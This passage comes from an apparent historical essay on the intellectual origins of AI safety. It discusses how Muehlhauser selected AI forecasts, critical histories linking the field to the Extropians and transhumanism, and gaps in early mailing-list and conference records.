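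Four years later, Muehlhauser was more open about how forecasts were selected. Contractors working with Yudkowsky's institute had gathered the collection he examined. Of its 65 forecasts of human-level AI, 18 came from a close group of 1990s futurists, many of them on the Extropians list or a related one. He acknowledged that people from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

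Recent critical histories address other questions. Powell objects to early histories of AI that celebrated its pioneers and treated Weizenbaum as a lone heretic, and in the Lake Como papers pioneers do raise some of Weizenbaum's concerns. Margaret Boden had also written that McCarthy refused to attend, but this was an error, as the records list him as an expert speaker.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the ambition to build general AI through the Extropians and other transhumanists back to twentieth-century eugenics. The same year, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how online forums, donors and career programmes had built AI safety into a field. These critics and the insiders largely agree about who influenced whom, which makes the transhumanists' influence hard to dispute, but they disagree about what that influence implies. An idea's origins are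 a good reason to look for hidden assumptions, such as a belief that some minds are worth more than others, but they cannot show that the idea is false. Critics who look for transhumanist roots may also overlook methods that came from elsewhere, such as Ng's.

### What is missing from the record

The Extropians' early discussions are the largest gap in the record. *AI Risk & Opportunity* states that the list was private before 1998, by agreement among its subscribers, and that publishing the older posts would require permission from everyone involved. But a reader who copied the archive to a new site found that it contained posts from 1996 and 1997. When he asked why, the only answer was "I probably got the year wrong." The original site had also blocked search engines, so even the public posts were hard to find.

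The list's posts from 1991 to 1995 remain private. This could distort the history in Yudkowsky's favour, because the public archive begins in the year he announced his first essay to the list. An idea that seems to start with him may already have been familiar to earlier members.

AIList should be easier to study, because Laws promised in *Welcome* to keep a copy of every issue. But there are so many issues that it is risky to conclude that a subject never came up. Three issues of the AIList Digest (1985) from August contain seminars, calls for papers and news of expert systems, with no debate about what machines should value, but by November the digest had reached issue 171 of that year's volume. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant matches and miss relevant material. One of the August issues contains the words "Goals and Values", but in a list of topics for a conference on office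 information systems. The AIList Digest (1985) for 18 November lists a report by Brian Smith of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, "Limits of Correctness in Computers", whose title mentions neither values nor safety. Smith argued that a proof can show only that a program matches a model of the world, and that the model may be wrong.

Some contributions were never recorded. The psychologist Jean Hayes Michie went to the 1972 conference at Lake Como, and her husband insisted that she was a full member. The director of the villa grouped her with the other participants' wives, and the written outline of the discussions leaves her out, so nobody can now tell which ideas were hers.
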